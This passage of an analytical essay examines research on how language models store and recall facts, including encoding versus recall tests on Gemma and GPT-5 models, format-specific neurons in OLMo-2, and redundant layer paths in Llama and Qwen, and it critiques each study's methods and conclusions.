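Direct recall rose from 6 percent of encoded facts in the smallest Gemma model to 47 percent in the largest, so access improved with size. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that making the models larger increased what they stored but did not necessarily improve what they could access. They cite the share of all facts that a model had encoded but could not recall, which rose from 13 to 32 percent. That share can rise even when access improves, because a model that has encoded few facts has few that it can fail to recall.

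The number of facts a model recalls is the number it has encoded times the share of those it can retrieve. Between the Gemma models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, direct recall therefore grew by

$$\frac{36.2}{10.4}=\frac{76.4}{42.9}\times\frac{0.474}{0.242}\approx 1.8\times 2.0$$

or about 3.5 times. Better retrieval contributed slightly more than extra storage. A quiz score would have shown only the overall increase, and the growth claim would have attributed all of it to storage.

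The split depends on how strict the two tests are. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to count as encoding a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question, it would count as encoding 99 percent of the facts but knowing only 66 percent, which is close to GPT-5's result. Answers about the same fact are surely not independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 also passed both forward questions for only 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, so a gap remains even without the reverse questions. Still, an ordinary quiz asks each question once, and better retrieval probably accounts for less of the gain there.

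Apparent gains in retrieval may also come partly from better storage. A model can store part of a fact without the rest, as in the capacity experiments. A passage of about 100 words might supply enough clues to fill in the rest, while a bare question would not. The model would then fail the knowledge test but pass the encoding test, even though part of the fact was missing.

Li found that open models of a given size got no better at obscure facts between 2023 and 2026. If smaller models stored many of these facts but failed to recall them, one might expect three years of better training to have helped. Either models of that size don't store the facts, or recalling them also takes a larger model.

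### Reciting and knowing

A model that completes a passage correctly may not have stored the fact, because it could have guessed the missing name from the context. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out passages where the name was easy to guess. Its instructions gave the example of a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa, where the country can be guessed from the city. The smallest Gemma encoded only 14 percent of the facts, which suggests that the filter worked reasonably well. Larger models guess better, though, so they may still have guessed some of the facts they appear to store.

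A more serious objection is that a model may recite a passage without having learned anything it could use elsewhere, just as people can sing a song in a language they don't speak. A model could learn that "Bobby Paterson" comes next in one paragraph without connecting him to Love and Money in any other context. Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 in a way that removed nearly all of its ability to recite memorized text but much less of its ability to answer trivia questions, which suggests that reciting and recalling are at least partly separate abilities.

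Whether a model can use a fact or only recite it matters little for measuring capacity, because a recited name takes up room in the parameters too. It matters more for inferring from trivia scores that large models are full of facts, because people who say this usually mean facts that a model can use. The encoding test shows that a fact is recoverable, which is the weakest sense of "stored". The knowledge test shows that a model can use the fact to answer several questions, but neither test shows where the model stores it.

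### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. The researchers conclude that strong models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smaller Gemma models, which had often failed to encode the rare facts.

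Encoding scores are close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for a gap between rare and popular facts, so comparing the gaps in percentage points is misleading. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5 percent against 0.5) but failed to recall them only 2.4 times as often (36.7 percent against 15.4). By that measure, rarity affects storage more than retrieval. "Rare" is relative here, since even the least popular of these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training text. Facts that appear on only one obscure web page may well be missing even from the largest models.

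Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 could answer both forward questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74 percent. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models had stored these facts in both directions and could recognise the answer without being able to produce it. Such facts would differ from the edits that failed on reversed statements, which appeared to be stored in one direction only. When the models were given four possible answers, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

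Multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one. For example, the reverse question about Paterson's band includes Friends Again as an option but also identifies it as the musicians' former band. But forward questions can have the same flaw, so it doesn't obviously explain why the gap between the two directions disappeared.

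### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones. Models trained to think before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. The Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, benefited less, and the largest of them recovered about 21 percent.

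It is odd that thinking helps at all with a question like where Oasis first played, which doesn't seem to require any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking may make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck.
- The model may infer the answer from other facts. Oasis came from Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
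- Writing down related details may bring the model closer to the context in which it learned the fact, and so help it retrieve the answer.

They reject luck as the explanation for models trained to think, because those models' answers became more consistently right. Step-by-step reasoning made the Gemma models more likely to get a question right occasionally but less likely to get it right consistently, so variety in their answers may explain much of their gain.

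Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval over inference because thinking recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that the models had not encoded. This comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 had failed to encode only about 100 facts, which were probably among the most obscure, and it may also have lacked the related facts it would need to infer them. Some of what looks like retrieval could still be inference.

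### Different neurons for different questions

These tests measure only what models write, so they can't show what happens inside a model when it answers one question correctly and another incorrectly. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model uses the same parameters each time it needs a particular fact, or different ones for different kinds of question.

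One of their five sets of facts covered countries' official languages, and one of their models was the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They asked about each language in six formats: an open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, a question asking which option is wrong, a true-or-false statement, and a question that names a landmark instead of its country. They used only the 22 countries for which the model did well in every format.

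For each country and format, they searched for a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads on which the answer depended. The search gave every component a score and adjusted the scores over 2,500 steps to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{nec}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{suff}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spec}}+10\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spar}}$$

Each term penalises a different way in which the set could fall short:

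- $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{nec}}$ (necessity) is high if the model can still answer with the set switched off. The target is chance, which is a probability of 0.25 for a question with four options and 0 for an open question.
- $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{suff}}$ (sufficiency) is high if the set cannot restore the answer. Elhelo and colleagues replaced the country's name with meaningless characters such as "xx", then put back the activations that these components have when the name is present.
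- $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spec}}$ (specificity) is high if the same interventions affect other countries in this format, or this country in other formats.
- $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{spar}}$ (sparsity) is high if the set is large.

They then tested the chosen sets on wordings that the search had not used. Switching off the set for one format lowered accuracy on that country in that format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same country in other formats, and on other countries in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Putting back the saved activations restored 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. The pattern was similar for the other relations and models, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

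They had forced the sets for different formats not to share components. When they dropped this rule, the sets for the same fact still overlapped very little. On average, two formats shared 5 percent of the neurons in either set, compared with 0.4 percent for random sets from the same layers.

Switching off a neuron or head has the same effect as deleting its parameters, so this is evidence about parameters as well as activations. It shows storage in the second sense, because the model uses these components when it answers. It is also evidence that well-known facts, at least, are not stored in one place. After the components for one format were deleted, the model could still answer in others, so its grammar presumably survived too, though short answers are a weak test of grammar.

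#### Whether the neurons hold the fact

The search may have found a way to block an answer without finding where the model stores it. An optimiser choosing among hundreds of thousands of components may be able to find a combination that disrupts almost any chosen answer and spares the rest, as the specificity term requires. Testing on new wordings shows that the disruption is reliable, but not that the fact was stored in those neurons. In Niu's small models with a memory, for example, zeroing the router removed nearly all recall even though the contents of the memory were intact.

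Elhelo and colleagues argue that a single shared store with a separate access route for each format can't explain their results. Deleting part of the shared store should impair recall of a fact in every format, and deleting an access route should impair recall of every fact in that format, but they saw neither. They add that a route specific to both a fact and a format would contain information about the fact. That is fair, but such a route could contain far less information than the fact itself. A useful control would divide several wordings of the same open question into two arbitrary groups and run the search on each. If the search also found separate neurons for these groups, the separation between formats would be much weaker evidence against a shared store.

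They also have evidence from training that doesn't depend on this search. They followed 230 facts through the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. If a model kept a single copy of each fact, then once it could give a capital city in one format, it should be able to give it in any other format it had learned. In 47.9 percent of 1,031 cases, the model could not do this by the expected point. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3 percent. The test is rather harsh, though, because it treats a model as able to handle a format once it gets a quarter of the facts right in that format. The model may fail on the others because it is still learning the format.

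#### Thinking around the damage

Elhelo and colleagues' results may help explain why reasoning recovers facts. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, they switched off the components for one format and asked which country a landmark was in. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. They then switched off the components for a different format, choosing the one that lowered accuracy most. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 percent for answers after reasoning.

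They conclude that reasoning draws on components that the model uses for other formats. This is plausible, since a model that writes out its reasoning may state the fact in several ways. But it can write up to 200 tokens before answering, so a damaged model has many more chances to make a mistake. This may partly explain why damaging other formats' components does more harm.

If a model does store a fact separately for different kinds of question, the extra versions use up parameters. A larger model could then use some of its added parameters to recall facts it already stores in response to more kinds of question. Those parameters would be used for facts, consistent with the growth claim, and trivia scores would rise, but the model wouldn't contain more facts.

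### Layers that the model can skip

A single answer may also have more than one possible route through a model. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers (whole transformer blocks) that have to process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 32 layers and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with 36, and took 2,000 prompts that each model completed correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German", the method has three steps:

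1. They freeze the activations at Merkel's name after a certain layer, so that every later layer receives the same frozen version. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the point where it has finished the necessary work on the name.
2. They run the model on the same prompt with "Bill Gates", which leads to "English", and save the activations at his name.
3. They try to jump from the model's initial representation of Merkel's name to as late a layer as possible, giving the skipped layers Gates's activations. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers. They then repeat the jump from the layer they reached.

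In the worked example, the necessary computation ends at layer 9. A jump to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, but a jump to layer 4 works. The next jump reaches layer 8.

On average, the necessary work ended at about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. The search found paths that used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. These paths skipped at least one layer in 33.1 percent of cases in Llama and 78.6 percent in Qwen. These numbers cover only the processing of the name. The remaining layers still have to process the rest of the prompt and produce the answer.

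Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the point where the model normally finishes. They found a different working path for 80.1 percent of the prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The new paths used more layers and ended much later, at about layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the beginning of the first path to the end of the second and still get the right answer.

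They conclude that a model stores a fact across several layers and can retrieve it in more than one way. This could explain why edits work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, since an edit might succeed at any necessary stage. But a layer can be necessary without holding any part of the fact. In the earlier example, a model needed several layers just to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". Some of the layers on Merkel's path may likewise establish who she is, while only one adds that her language is German. Different kinds of fact did tend to depend on different layers, which suggests that the layers do more than identify names. But those facts were also about different kinds of things, and identifying their names could have required different layers.

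The second paths are evidence for storage only in the weakest sense. Hochman and colleagues had to disrupt the model's normal processing to make it use them, and they say it is unclear whether it uses them in an ordinary run. Where the paths ended also depended on the method. In Llama, they ended at about layer 18 rather than 14 when the experimenters gave the skipped layers a frozen copy of Merkel's activations instead of Gates's. If a damaged model can switch to such a path on its own, deleting a layer that it normally uses might leave the answer unchanged, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the layer plays no part.
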